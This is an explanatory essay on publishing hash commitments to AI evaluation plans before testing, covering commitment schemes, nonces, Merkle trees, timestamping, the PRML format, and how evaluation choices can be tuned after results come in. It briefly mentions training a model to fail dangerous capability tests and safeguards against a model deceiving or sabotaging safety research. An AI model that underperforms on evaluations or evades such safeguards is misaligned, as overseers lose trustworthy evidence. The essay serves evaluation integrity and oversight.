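# Hash commitments to AI evaluation plans before testing begins

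## The problem and the proposal

A hash commitment to an evaluation plan is a short string of characters, called a hash, that an AI developer or outside evaluator publishes before testing a model. A standard program computes the hash from the file containing the plan, and changing even a comma in the file produces a different, unpredictable hash. After the tests, the developer or evaluator releases the plan, and anyone can run the same program on it and compare the result with the published hash. If the two match, the plan has not changed since the hash was published.

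The evaluation plan specifies what the developer will test, on which model, with which tasks and settings, and how it will score and interpret the results. Such plans matter most for dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. Several leading AI companies regularly publish the results of these tests in reports that accompany new models, and outsiders often have little other information about these capabilities.

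### What a developer decides

Suppose a developer plans twelve evaluations of a new model. One has 100 cyberattack tasks, and the developer's safety policy requires stronger protections before release if the model solves at least 50% of them. This 50% is the decision threshold, the score at which a result changes what the developer must do or may claim.

Before anyone can compare a score with the threshold, people at the company have to make many decisions. They have to choose the 100 tasks and how hard they should be. They also have to decide whether the model gets a web browser and debugging tools, how much computing it may use on each task, and whether to fine-tune it (train it further) on similar problems first. The prompts, tools, attempts, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do are called elicitation. To score the results, they have to decide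 whether a partial break-in counts and who judges. At the end, someone decides which of the twelve results go into the report.

Small choices here can change a score a lot. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of solving each task on a single attempt, and attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 30 of the 100. If a task counts as solved when either of two attempts works, the expected score is 1 − 0.7² = 51%, which is over the threshold.

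Or say the model solves 52 tasks, and an engineer reading the transcripts finds that five of those tasks had a flaw that gave the answer away. Dropping those five leaves 47 out of 95, or 49.5%, just under the threshold. Dropping them may be right, but the engineer might not have searched as hard for flawed tasks if the first count had been 40.

A reader of the finished report can't tell whether the developer chose its procedure before or after seeing results, because the report describes only the final version. The statement that the model solved 47 of 95 tasks with one attempt each is true whether the developer settled on one attempt before testing or after seeing the results with two attempts. The developer can write that it fixed the threshold in advance, but the reader has only its word. Omissions are even harder to spot, because a reader who sees nine evaluations in the report has no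 way to know that there were twelve.

Which way should a suspicious reader expect the choices to lean? On an ordinary benchmark, a public test of coding or mathematics for instance, a high score helps to sell the model, so the temptation is to be generous: more attempts, more computing, the best of several prompts. On a dangerous capability evaluation a low score suits the developer, because a score over the threshold brings delay, extra safeguards or the loss of a reassuring claim. (The two can mix. A company that sells its model to security teams has some reason to want a high cyberattack score as well.)

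Low scores are also much easier to produce than high ones. A model fails when it lacks the skill, but it also fails when the prompt is clumsy or a tool crashes, and a developer that is happy with the failure has little reason to look for the cause. A forum post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, recommends that labs turn each capability threshold into an evaluation score and leave a safety buffer in case they are under-eliciting the capability. This is sensible advice about where to set the threshold, but it doesn't help an outsider find out whether a lab changed the threshold or the buffer after the scores came in.

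### How little published reports reveal

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) provide the best available measure of current reporting. They gathered public evaluation results into one database and checked what information came with each score. On 4 June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

For an ordinary test, they looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum length of its output. For agentic tests, in which the model acts over many steps with tools, they also looked for the software that ran the test, the plan of the run and its limits. Of 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of these details. Maximum length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. The fields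 for the plan and the limits were empty for every agentic test.

Developers reported fewer of the basic settings than third parties did. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the model's developer and a third party. On average, the developers' entries filled in 0.0% of the basic settings fields, and the third parties' entries filled in 16.6%.

The database draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, and Reuel and colleagues say it is not a complete census. It could easily miss a setting that a developer printed deep in a long PDF, so the 0.0% probably makes developers look more secretive than they are. The benchmarks are also public tests of all kinds, and the tests that companies build in-house to look for dangerous capabilities may be documented better or worse. Still, 96.5% is high enough that the general pattern would hold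 even if the true figure were quite different.

The missing settings would matter less if readers could check one organisation's score against another's, but for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale in 94 of 181 cases. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, three organisations' scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Reuel and colleagues think such differences probably come from the setup.

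Even if every developer filled in every field, readers would know, for example, that the temperature was 0.7, but not when the developer chose it.

Medicine and the social sciences have long faced this problem, and they use preregistration to address it. Researchers file a study's questions, methods and planned analysis in a dated record before they collect the data, so anyone can later compare the published paper with that record.

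The *Evaluation Cards* database has a field for a link to a preregistration, which is 0.0% filled across the 635 benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left commitments made before a run out of the database, on the grounds that they belong in separate preregistration systems. Their software also appears never to fill this field automatically, nor the neighbouring field that records whether a benchmark is still in use, which is also 0.0% filled. The empty preregistration field is therefore not proof that nobody in AI preregisters evaluations, and the number of preregistered evaluations remains unknown.

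### The four steps

Some AI researchers do preregister. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers registered their datasets, 11 test configurations, exclusion rules and thresholds on 25 March 2026, then tested six models that came out afterwards, so they could hardly have tuned the plan to those models' results. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, is a general six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase and finish the sixth with a report that explains every departure from the plan.

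Publishing a plan for testing a model's cyberattack abilities may expose dangerous tasks. It also lets a developer train its model on those tasks, or train it to fail them where low scores are welcome. Publishing a hash of the plan instead avoids both problems, because it commits the developer to the plan without revealing it.

1. **Write the plan.** The developer in the example writes down all twelve evaluations, including the 100 cyberattack tasks, one attempt at each, the tools, the computing budget, the scoring rules and the 50% threshold. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which concerns the auditing of AI research agents, has a similar list of what to settle before a run: the task, the model, the information and tools it gets, the budgets, the rules for selecting results and for stopping, and the statistical analysis.
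2. **Publish its hash.** The developer adds a nonce to the file, a long random string that stops outsiders from finding the contents by guessing. It then computes the hash and publishes it. The published value is the commitment. To be of much use it needs a timestamp, meaning independent evidence that the hash existed no later than a given moment. It also helps to have a registry, a public list that shows how many commitments each developer has made and when.
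3. **Run the tests.**
4. **Open the plan and account for deviations.** Opening means releasing the plan together with its nonce, so that others can recompute the hash. A deviation is any difference between the plan as committed and the evaluation as carried out or reported. The developer lists each one and gives its reason.

In the example of the engineer and the five flawed tasks, the fourth step shows that the opened plan has 100 tasks and the report has 95. The developer now has to explain the gap, most naturally by describing the flaw and printing both scores, 52% and 49.5%. Readers may well accept the lower score, but they will also know that there was a choice and that it decided which side of the threshold the model landed on.

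Evaluators can deviate from a plan without doing anything wrong. Carro and colleagues expect deviations, and under their protocol evaluators should adjust the plan when a pilot run exposes a fault and document the change. Punishing every deviation would only push developers to write vague plans.

A sceptical reader would want to be shown that the plan is unchanged, that it came before the results, that the developer didn't drop any evaluations, and that the test it ran was the one it planned. A matching hash on its own establishes only that the plan is unchanged.

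### Who commits

The developer, an outside evaluator, or both can make the commitment. A developer's commitment covers its internal tests, which outsiders see least. An evaluator's commitment covers its own tasks and scoring. It also keeps the tasks hidden so the developer can't study them, even though the evaluator can no longer change them.

Outside evaluators, however, cannot always plan in much detail. They often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). An evaluator that gets a model a few days before release, and doesn't know until then which tools will work with it, can fix its tasks and scoring rules in advance but perhaps not its elicitation. The developer's choice of what access to give also affects the score. That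 seems a good reason for both the evaluator and the developer to commit, with the developer stating what access it will give and for how long.

### Where the idea already exists

Hashes have appeared in AI testing before, for other purposes. In *Hashmarks*, experts publish hashes of the correct answers to a sensitive test, and developers hash their model's answers to see whether they match. This protects the answers but still allows the method of testing to change. *Safety cases we can check together*, another forum post, applies the commit-now, reveal-later pattern to the AI system itself. The developer puts a copy in escrow, and people can check on a preset schedule that its hash matches that of the system in use.

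The specific idea of hashing an evaluation plan appears in an appendix to *Evaluation Cards*. There Reuel and colleagues print a long checklist, which they distilled from 730 recommendations in 52 papers and are now putting to experts. One item asks reports to mention any "verifiable cryptographic commitment mechanisms (e.g. hashes of non-public preregistration)". Other items ask which thresholds the evaluators specified in advance, which deviations they recorded, and whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting it. So the pieces are all on the list, but the hash gets half a line in brackets, with nothing on how to do it. (Only 7 of the 730 recommendations had prompting and elicitation as their main theme, which is surprisingly few given how much elicitation can do to a score.)

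Working examples come from small research projects. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on how language models handle conflicting information, the researchers listed their system, the commands for the baselines, the data files, the scoring program and their hypotheses in one file, with hashes, before the models produced any output on a test. They then ran each test once. When they found a measurement flaw in their earlier tests, they amended the plan for the third test before reading any of its answers or scores, and hashed the amendment too.

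*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses an automatic check that recomputes the plan's hash every time someone changes the project's files. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) has the strictest rule on deviations. The researchers committed their decision rules before reading the results and logged later changes with reasons. Any unlogged change invalidates the whole exercise ("silent deviation voids the gate").

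These projects show that a small team can manage the mechanics. They provide less evidence of how well the scheme would work under pressure, since none of them tested for dangerous capabilities, where a company's release may depend on a low score.

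## How a hash binds its author to a document

A commitment scheme lets someone fix a choice now and reveal it later, and lets others check that it never changed. Cryptographers developed the idea in the early 1980s, partly to let two people toss a coin over the telephone. Alice calls heads or tails, and Bob tosses the coin and reports how it landed. Bob can lie about the result if he hears the call before he reports, and Alice can lie about her call if she reveals it only afterward. To prevent both, Alice first sends Bob a commitment to her call. Bob then tosses the coin and reports the result, and Alice reveals her call, which Bob checks against the commitment.

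For an evaluation plan, the developer can build the commitment from a hash function:

C = H(nonce, document)

Here H is the hash function, the document is the plan, the nonce is a long random string, and C is the value the developer publishes.

The scheme is *hiding* if C reveals nothing useful about the plan. More precisely, an outsider given C and two plans, one of which was used to make C, can't pick the right plan more reliably than by tossing a coin. This matters before the tests, when people could exploit early knowledge of the tasks or the threshold. The scheme is *binding* if the developer can't find two different plans, each with some nonce, for which H produces the same C. This matters after the tests, when the developer might wish it had committed to a different plan.

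No scheme can guarantee both properties against someone with unlimited computing power. If C could have come from two plans, such a person could find both and open whichever suited them. If C could have come from only one plan, they could find it by trying every possible input. In practice, a scheme's security therefore depends on how much computing an attack would take.

### Committing, opening and checking

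1. The developer finishes the plan, saves it as a single file and stops editing. It keeps copies in more than one place, because without the exact file it can never open the commitment, and outsiders can't tell a lost file from an embarrassing one.
2. It draws a nonce of 32 bytes from the computer's secure random number generator and puts it in front of the file's contents. A phrase that an employee thought up won't do, since people are bad at being random.
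3. It runs a hash function over the nonce and file together. The usual choice is SHA-256, a US government standard, which produces 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. The developer publishes those characters, names the hash function and the length of the nonce, and obtains a timestamp.
4. After the tests, it opens the commitment by releasing the file and the nonce.
5. A reader joins the two, runs SHA-256 and compares the 64 characters. This takes about a second and needs no help from the developer, so a reader can do it years later.

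The developer has to fix the nonce's length in advance because the hash function receives the nonce and the plan as one unbroken run of bytes. If the developer could decide afterwards where the nonce ends, it could count the plan's first paragraph as part of the nonce. This would remove the paragraph from the plan without changing the hash.

### Why the file needs one exact form

A hash function works on the bytes in a file, regardless of their meaning. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Many text editors add an invisible line break at the end of a file, which changes the hash to one that begins 5891b5b5. Windows and Linux mark the ends of lines differently, and a word processor may update hidden details each time somebody saves a document. A developer can therefore fail the check without having changed anything of substance.

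For a plan written in prose, the remedy is to keep the original file, never save it again and release that file. This is harder when software writes the plan or reads it back in. Cüneyt Öztürk ran into this problem in 2026 with PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), an open format he designed for committing to the success criteria of a machine-learning test. In *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*, he describes writing software for the format in Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust. The number 0.000001 came out as 1.0e-06 in Python, 1e-6 in JavaScript and 0.000001 in Rust, so a single criterion had three hashes. Go's standard way of storing the fields put them in random order, so every output had different bytes until he sorted the fields himself.

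Öztürk's answer was a canonical form, the only permitted way to write a given set of criteria. falsify's *Playground*, a web page that shows the canonical form as the user types, lists the form's main requirements: one text encoding, one kind of line ending, fields in sorted order and one line break at the end. *Crovia Seal v1* (2026), a draft standard for signed records of AI output, restricts its files to a single form for the same reason.

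The opposite fault, one file with two readings, is more dangerous. Suppose a plan has the line "threshold: 50" near the top and "threshold: 70" near the bottom. Some programs keep the first value they find and others keep the last, so the developer can choose between thresholds after seeing the score without changing the file or its hash. To prevent this, Öztürk's entry for PRML in the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority's official register of internet file types (IANA, 2026) requires software to reject files that contain duplicate fields or certain invisible characters. A prose plan that contradicts itself has the same weakness, but only a careful editor can fix it.

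### Why the nonce has to be random

An outsider can't reverse the hash function to recover the plan from C, but can guess a plan, hash it and check whether the result matches C. The fewer plausible plans there are, the more likely this is to work.

Suppose evaluators use a standard plan form with only three blanks. The threshold is a whole percentage from 0 to 100 (101 values), the number of attempts per task is from 1 to 100, and the tasks come from one of 20 known sets. That makes 101 × 100 × 20 = 202,000 possible plans. An ordinary laptop can hash more than a million short texts a second, so without a nonce, anyone with the form and the hash could find the plan almost at once. If an outside evaluator had made the commitment, the developer could learn which of the 20 sets to prepare its model for.

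With a nonce, the outsider has to guess both the plan and the nonce. A 32-byte nonce has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, far too many to try.

Adding a nonce of 32 random bytes takes very little effort, and it's worth doing even for a plan full of unpublished tasks that may be impossible to guess. Drafts can leak, and without a nonce, anyone holding a leaked copy could hash it and learn whether it was the final version.

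*Hashmarks*, Paul Bricman's 2023 scheme of hashed exam answers, can't use a secret nonce because developers hash their own model's answers, so everything else that goes into the hash must be public. Bricman's protocol adds the question to the answer before hashing. This addition, called a salt, stops an attacker from preparing one table of hashed answers and using it on every question. It doesn't stop someone from guessing the answer to a single question, and two guesses are enough if the answer is yes or no.

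Bricman therefore wants questions whose answers are obscure but have only one correct spelling, such as the standard name of a chemical. He also recommends a deliberately slow hash function. With one of the settings he describes, a single hash takes about a minute on one core of a consumer processor. At that speed, hashing the 202,000 plans would take one core 140 days, though someone who rented 140 cores could finish in a day.

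Language models make guessing easier. Bricman points out that a model that usually gets an answer wrong on the first try may still get it right within a hundred tries, which take less than two hours at a minute each. He accepts this because he aims to make the answers hard to recover, not impossible. Committing to an evaluation plan is easier, because nobody needs to check anything against C until the nonce is revealed.

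### The 2008 election prediction

In November 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to predict the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They said they would publish only a hash of the prediction to avoid influencing voters, and they used MD5, a hash function from 1992 that was still common. They explained that they had actually prepared twelve PDF files, each naming a different winner and all with the same MD5 hash. If any of the twelve won, they could reveal the file with that name as their prediction.

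The trick depends on how MD5 processes a file, which is to read it in 64-byte blocks and update a 128-bit running value after each one. Files that name different winners reach different running values. Stevens and his colleagues calculated junk data that, placed after the names, made the running values equal again. The rest of each file was identical, so the values stayed equal through to the final hash. The junk sat in a part of the PDF that viewing software doesn't display.

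A developer could do the same with an evaluation plan. It would prepare twelve plans with thresholds from 30% to 85% in steps of five points, publish their shared hash, and pick one after seeing the score. Adding a nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the developer chooses the nonce too.

As far as anyone knows, it isn't feasible to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Such pairs must exist, since there are more possible files than possible hashes, but finding one by brute force would take around 2¹²⁸ hashes. At 10²¹ hashes a second, roughly the combined speed of the world's Bitcoin miners, that would take about ten billion years. Cryptographers broke MD5 by finding flaws in its design that made brute force unnecessary. The corresponding published attacks on SHA-256 produce matching files only for cut-down versions with about half of its 64 rounds of mixing.

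None of this proves that SHA-256 is secure, and someone might eventually find two different documents with the same SHA-256 hash. This happened to SHA-1, which dates from 1995 and replaced MD5 in many uses. It lasted until 2017, when Stevens and others published two different PDFs with the same SHA-1 hash.

If someone later learns to make different files with the same hash, old commitments should mostly survive. A developer that cheats by preparing several plans with the same hash must have them ready on the day it commits. If it commits honestly in 2026 and learns how to make matching files in 2035, its hash is already public, and it would have to find a second plan that fits that value. This is far harder than making two files match when you can adjust both, and nobody can do it in practice even for MD5. But readers in 2035 would need good evidence that the hash dates from 2026.

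### Opening one task out of a thousand

If the developer publishes one hash of the whole plan, it must reveal the whole plan before anyone can check it against the hash. This is awkward if the plan includes 1,000 cyberattack tasks and some of them are too dangerous to publish. A Merkle tree lets the developer commit to all the tasks with a single hash and reveal them one at a time.

The developer gives each task its own nonce and hashes the two together, which produces 1,000 hashes. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 500. It repeats this to get 250, 125, 63, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and then one hash, called the root. (When the number is odd, the leftover hash moves up a level by itself.) The plan includes the root and the number of tasks in place of the tasks themselves.

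To open task 417, the developer releases the task, its nonce and the ten hashes needed to compute the root from them, one from each level of the tree. A reader hashes the task with its nonce, joins the result to the first of the ten hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. The final result should match the published root. The ten hashes total 320 bytes, however long the tasks are. To pass off a different task 417, the developer would need two inputs with the same hash somewhere along the branch, so the tree is as binding as SHA-256. The tree also has to mark single tasks and joined pairs differently, or a dishonest developer could present a pair of hashes as a task. Algorand, a blockchain, commits to long lists of data in the same way.

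Each task needs its own nonce because the first of the ten hashes is that of the neighbouring task. If all 1,000 tasks shared a nonce, opening task 417 would reveal it, and anyone could then test guesses against the neighbour's hash. If the tasks came from a public pool of 5,000, identifying the neighbour would take at most 5,000 guesses. The next hash up covers two tasks, and a laptop could try all 25 million possible pairs in well under a minute. Separate nonces keep the neighbouring tasks hidden. The developer doesn't need to store 1,000 nonces, because it can derive them all from one secret key and still release them individually.

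A task that stays closed could contain anything or be blank. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks are blank, and the developer plans to fill them in later or never mention them again. If the developer chooses which tasks to open, readers will never see a blank one. If someone else picks 20 tasks at random, the chance of finding at least one blank is about 65%, and with 60 tasks it is about 96%. So a developer that wants credit for a partly opened plan should let an outsider choose the sample, perhaps showing that person the dangerous tasks in private.

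### Dating a hash

A hash does not show when it was made. The developer can type any date into the plan, and a computer dates files using a clock that its owner can set, so a reliable timestamp has to come from someone other than the developer.

A developer can get the hash timestamped by an authority that follows RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The developer sends the authority the hash and keeps the plan. The authority adds the current time, uses its private key to sign the hash and time together, and returns the result, called a token. Anyone with the authority's public key can check the signature, even if the authority has since closed.

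The reader has to trust that the timestamping authority keeps an accurate clock, doesn't backdate tokens for its customers, and hasn't had its private key stolen, since a thief could sign any date. A developer can lower these risks by getting tokens from two unrelated authorities, because both would have to fail in the same way to support a false date.

A public append-only log requires a different kind of trust. One example is Rekor, part of Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. The log's operator adds each new entry to a growing Merkle tree and regularly signs the current root. The developer receives the few hashes that connect its entry to a signed root, as in the opening of task 417. Anyone who saved last month's root can demand proof that this month's tree still contains all of last month's entries in the same order. The operator therefore can't remove an old entry or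 insert a new one among the old ones without risking detection.

This works only if somebody outside the log saves the roots and compares them. Without that comparison, a dishonest operator could show one tree to the developer and a different one to everybody else undetected. A log is also better evidence of the order of entries than of when they were made, because readers must trust the operator for the times unless an outside authority has signed them too.

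Blockchains can also date a hash. *CIP 0190* proposes a standard way to store such records in transactions on the Cardano blockchain, where the time of the block serves as the date. The reader has to trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite its history. In 1995, the company Surety began printing hashes in the classified pages of the *New York Times*. To change one, a forger would have to alter the copies held in many libraries.

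Any timestamping method shows that the hash existed by a certain time, but the developer may already have run the tests by then.

### PRML

PRML combines most of these pieces. It centers on a manifest, a short text file with nine required fields. The table lists these fields with the values from a sample manifest in Öztürk's *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*.

| Field | What it records | Value in the sample |
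|---|---|---|
| version | The edition of the format | prml/0.1 |
| claim_id | An identifier for this commitment | A 32-digit code |
| created_at | When the producer wrote the manifest | 1 May 2026, 09:00 UTC |
| metric | What the test measures | auroc, a measure of how well a model separates two groups |
| comparator | Which side of the threshold counts as a pass | >= |
| threshold | The score to compare with | 0.85 |
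| dataset | The name and hash of the test data | credit-default-2026 |
| seed | The starting number for random choices | 314159 |
| producer | Who is making the claim | studio-11.co |

The dataset field contains a hash of its own, so a short manifest can bind its producer to a very large set of test questions. In the sample, that hash is the SHA-256 hash of an empty file. It's evidently a placeholder, but software that checks only the form of a manifest would accept it. A reader would notice this only by recognising the value or asking for the data.

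A free program called falsify puts the manifest into canonical form, computes its SHA-256 hash and records the hash, a step that Öztürk calls locking. After the test, the user enters the score, and the program returns PASS if the score meets the threshold, FAIL if it doesn't, or TAMPERED if the manifest no longer matches the recorded hash.

Öztürk demonstrates this with a manifest that requires an accuracy of at least 0.85. A score of 0.934 gives the verdict PASS. He then lowers the threshold to 0.80 and enters the same score. The start of the hash changes from 9cb2a71b to 77559d46, and the verdict becomes TAMPERED, even though 0.934 is above both thresholds.

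With another command, the user can send the manifest to a public registry and get back an RFC 3161 token and a Rekor entry, which anyone can later check offline. This combination is sensible, but both pieces of evidence depend on one project, Sigstore. falsify checks the token against the certificate of Sigstore's timestamping authority, and Rekor is also part of Sigstore. A developer with a lot at stake might want a second, unrelated authority.

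Öztürk is fairly open about PRML's limits. In a funding appeal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, he writes that PRML doesn't prove that a result is correct, only that "the bar was locked first". Even that slightly overstates what it proves. According to the message his own program prints after checking a receipt, the manifest existed no later than the time given, but this doesn't show that the run came afterwards or that any reported result is true. The score in a PASS verdict is a number that somebody typed. The largest item in the appeal, at $13,000, is tying the commitment to evidence from the run, which Öztürk calls the main remaining technical gap. He also warns in the IANA entry that a producer can keep its manifest private, run the test and publish only if it likes the outcome.

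The nine fields also omit much of what an evaluation plan has to settle, including the model, the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget, although the format has an optional field for code. In the cyberattack example, unless the developer wrote the number of attempts into the name of the metric, it could allow either one or two per task under the same manifest. That choice alone could move the expected score across the threshold.

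PRML doesn't appear to use a nonce. The sample manifest has none, and neither the program's page nor the IANA entry mentions one. Öztürk writes in that entry that the format's security properties concern "integrity and ordering, not confidentiality", and by default the registry publishes the whole manifest. This makes sense for a company that wants to announce its accuracy target, but less so for dangerous capability evaluations.

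The missing nonce could matter in sealed mode, which publishes only the hash and the timestamps, because the metric, the threshold and the producer may all be easy to guess. The claim_id probably protects a sealed manifest. The program fills this field with a standard UUIDv7 identifier, which combines the current time with up to 74 random bits. That is enough to defeat casual guessing, so the identifier serves as a nonce by accident. The hash of an unpublished dataset would help too. But a user can type in an identifier by hand, as Öztürk evidently did in the sample, where it consists mostly of zeros. He also suggests numbering the identifiers in sequence as one remedy for unpublished manifests, which would remove the randomness. A separate nonce field would allow sequential numbering without losing this protection.

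The canonical form is also still changing. On 15 November 2026 Öztürk published a three-part correction to the specification, with new rules on, for example, which spellings count as a number. The set of faulty files that PRML software must reject had grown from 20 in September to 60. Öztürk reports on Manifund that earlier in the year, stricter rules caused the registry to demote its own flagship record, which he left on public view. Anyone who commits to a plan today and expects to open it in five years needs its manifest to remain valid, and he has since promised that a manifest valid under one version of the format will always be valid under that version.

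So far Öztürk has done all the checking. He wrote all four versions of the software, and he concedes in a second appeal, *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, that their agreement is therefore weak evidence. He is asking for $6,000 to pay an outsider to attack the design. $1,500 of that would pay for testing the binding property, which means that a sealed commitment can't be opened to criteria other than the ones that went in. If he raises only $4,500, that test will have to wait.

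## What the plan must fix to expose later changes of method

If a plan omits the number of attempts per task, as a PRML manifest can, the developer can choose the number after seeing the results and still pass every check. Any choice left open until the results are in lets the developer pick among scores, even the choice of which of several identical runs to report.

### Choosing among runs

Suppose the model in the cyberattack example would solve 52% of such tasks in the long run, 2 points above the 50% threshold. Its score on any 100 tasks will differ from 52% by chance. The standard error, the typical size of this difference, is √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 100), or about 5 points. The threshold is therefore only 0.4 standard errors below the true rate, so a developer that runs the test once, with no tricks, has about a 34% chance of missing a model that should trigger the stronger protections.

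Now suppose the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score. All five runs reach the threshold with probability 0.655⁵, or about 12%, so at least one falls below it about 88% of the time. The lowest of the five will average around 46%. (These figures use the normal approximation. Counting in whole tasks gives 31% for one run and 84% for five.)

If the developer commits to averaging the five runs, the standard error shrinks to 2.2 points and the chance of a result below 50% is 19%. The model therefore passes either 19% or 88% of the time, depending on the rule for scoring the five runs, which the plan can state in one line.

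These calculations assume that the runs are independent, for instance because each one uses fresh tasks from a large pool. In practice a developer is more likely to rerun the same 100 tasks, and the model will tend to solve the same easy ones and fail the same hard ones. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of the same 500 software repair tasks under each of twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature. Within a combination, the highest and lowest scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. One model averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with the 2.1 points expected from independent draws. Another averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, compared with an expected 2.2.

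If the cyberattack tasks behave similarly, reruns of the same set would vary by about 3 points instead of 5. A single run on a random set of 100 tasks would still have a 34% chance of falling below the threshold. The chance that at least one of five reruns does so would drop from 88% to about 63%, which is still nearly double the chance for a single run. Reruns may vary more on long tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, runs differed most on complex tasks that spanned several applications, because early differences between runs grew as the work went on.

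### Choosing among methods

A developer who reruns a test with identical settings gets the narrowest range of scores to choose from. Changing a setting such as temperature can widen that range. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model solved 31.4% of the tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0.

The way a developer counts attempts can matter even more. The model that averaged 34.4% on single attempts solved 52.9% of the tasks at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% of them all five times. All three figures correctly describe the same runs, but only the 52.9% figure exceeds a 50% threshold, and the other two are far below it.

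A developer can also choose when to stop testing. Suppose it stops if the model scores below 50% on the first 100 tasks, and otherwise runs another 100 fresh tasks and pools the results. If the model's true success rate is 52%, this raises the chance that the developer can report a score below 50% from 34% to about 43%, even though running more tasks seems more careful.

Three prompts, two sets of tools, two time limits and two ways of treating crashed runs combine into 24 versions of one test, and an engineer could defend any of them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human tendency to shift estimates towards a number one has just seen. The versions differed in choices such as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, language models showed the human bias,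 no bias or the opposite bias.

The search need not be deliberate. An engineer who investigates a surprising score and accepts an expected one is also selecting results.

### Two late decisions in 2026

Developers sometimes decide questions of method late. In two cases from February 2026, outsiders could see that this had happened but had trouble judging what it meant.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had to judge whether the model could fully automate AI research. Most of the planned tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.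 Five of the 16 chose an answer other than "unlikely", the lowest option. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and it expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also worried that employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It saw no reason to expect strong pressure in this case, though it had read only summaries of the exchanges. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but based that view on other evidence.

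The follow-up may well have cleared up real misunderstandings. But Anthropic followed up selectively with people whose answers implied more risk, and some of the other eleven may have misread the question too. A plan could have named in advance who would get a follow-up, and required both the first and the final answers in the report. (Anthropic did disclose the five initial answers, which is how readers know about them.)

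The other case concerns the action that a threshold triggers. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with High cybersecurity capability as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog, the Midas Project, objected that OpenAI's safety framework then required special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had clarified the wording in the safety report released with the model, writing that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability.

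OpenAI may have meant this all along. A hash of the framework would not have helped, because the two sides agreed on the text but not on its meaning. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by stating, before testing, the condition, a test for long-range autonomy, and the score that would count as having it.

### What the developer has to write down

The table lists each item a plan needs to settle, and what a developer could do after seeing a score if the plan had left that item open.

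| Item | What the developer writes in the plan | What it could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, who hosts it, and whether its safeguards are on | Report a weaker version, or one that refuses the tasks |
| Tasks and exclusions | The tasks or their root hash, and the faults that remove a task | Look for faults only in tasks the model solved |
| Elicitation | Word-for-word prompts, tools, temperature, computing budget and fine-tuning | Report the setup that worked worst |
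| Attempts | The number per task, and whether one success, every attempt or the average counts | Switch to the count that gives a lower score |
| Scoring and grader | The scoring program, or the grading model's version and instructions; how to count refusals and crashes | Regrade the close calls |
| Stopping rule | The number of runs, and when to repeat a failed one | Add tasks until the score falls |
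| Analysis | How to combine runs and allow for chance | Report the lowest run |
| Threshold | The score, and what happens if the result equals it | Move it |
| Action | What the developer must do, under what conditions and by when | Reinterpret the requirement |

Vaccaro wants researchers to identify the model precisely, writing "gpt-4-0125-preview" and not just "GPT-4", and to record the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If a model's files are public, researchers can give the hash of the exact file.

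The analysis needs a rule for chance errors. A cautious developer could commit to treating the model as over the threshold unless the whole 95% confidence interval lies below 50%. With 100 tasks, the model would then have to score 40% or less. A model with a true rate of 52% would do that only about 1% of the time. But the rule would also treat a model with a true rate of 45% as over the threshold about four times in five. Reasonable people could prefer this rule or the simpler one, but the developer should choose before it knows which one helps it.

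Exclusions show how far a vague sentence can stretch. Suppose the developer writes:

> We will remove flawed tasks before calculating the score.

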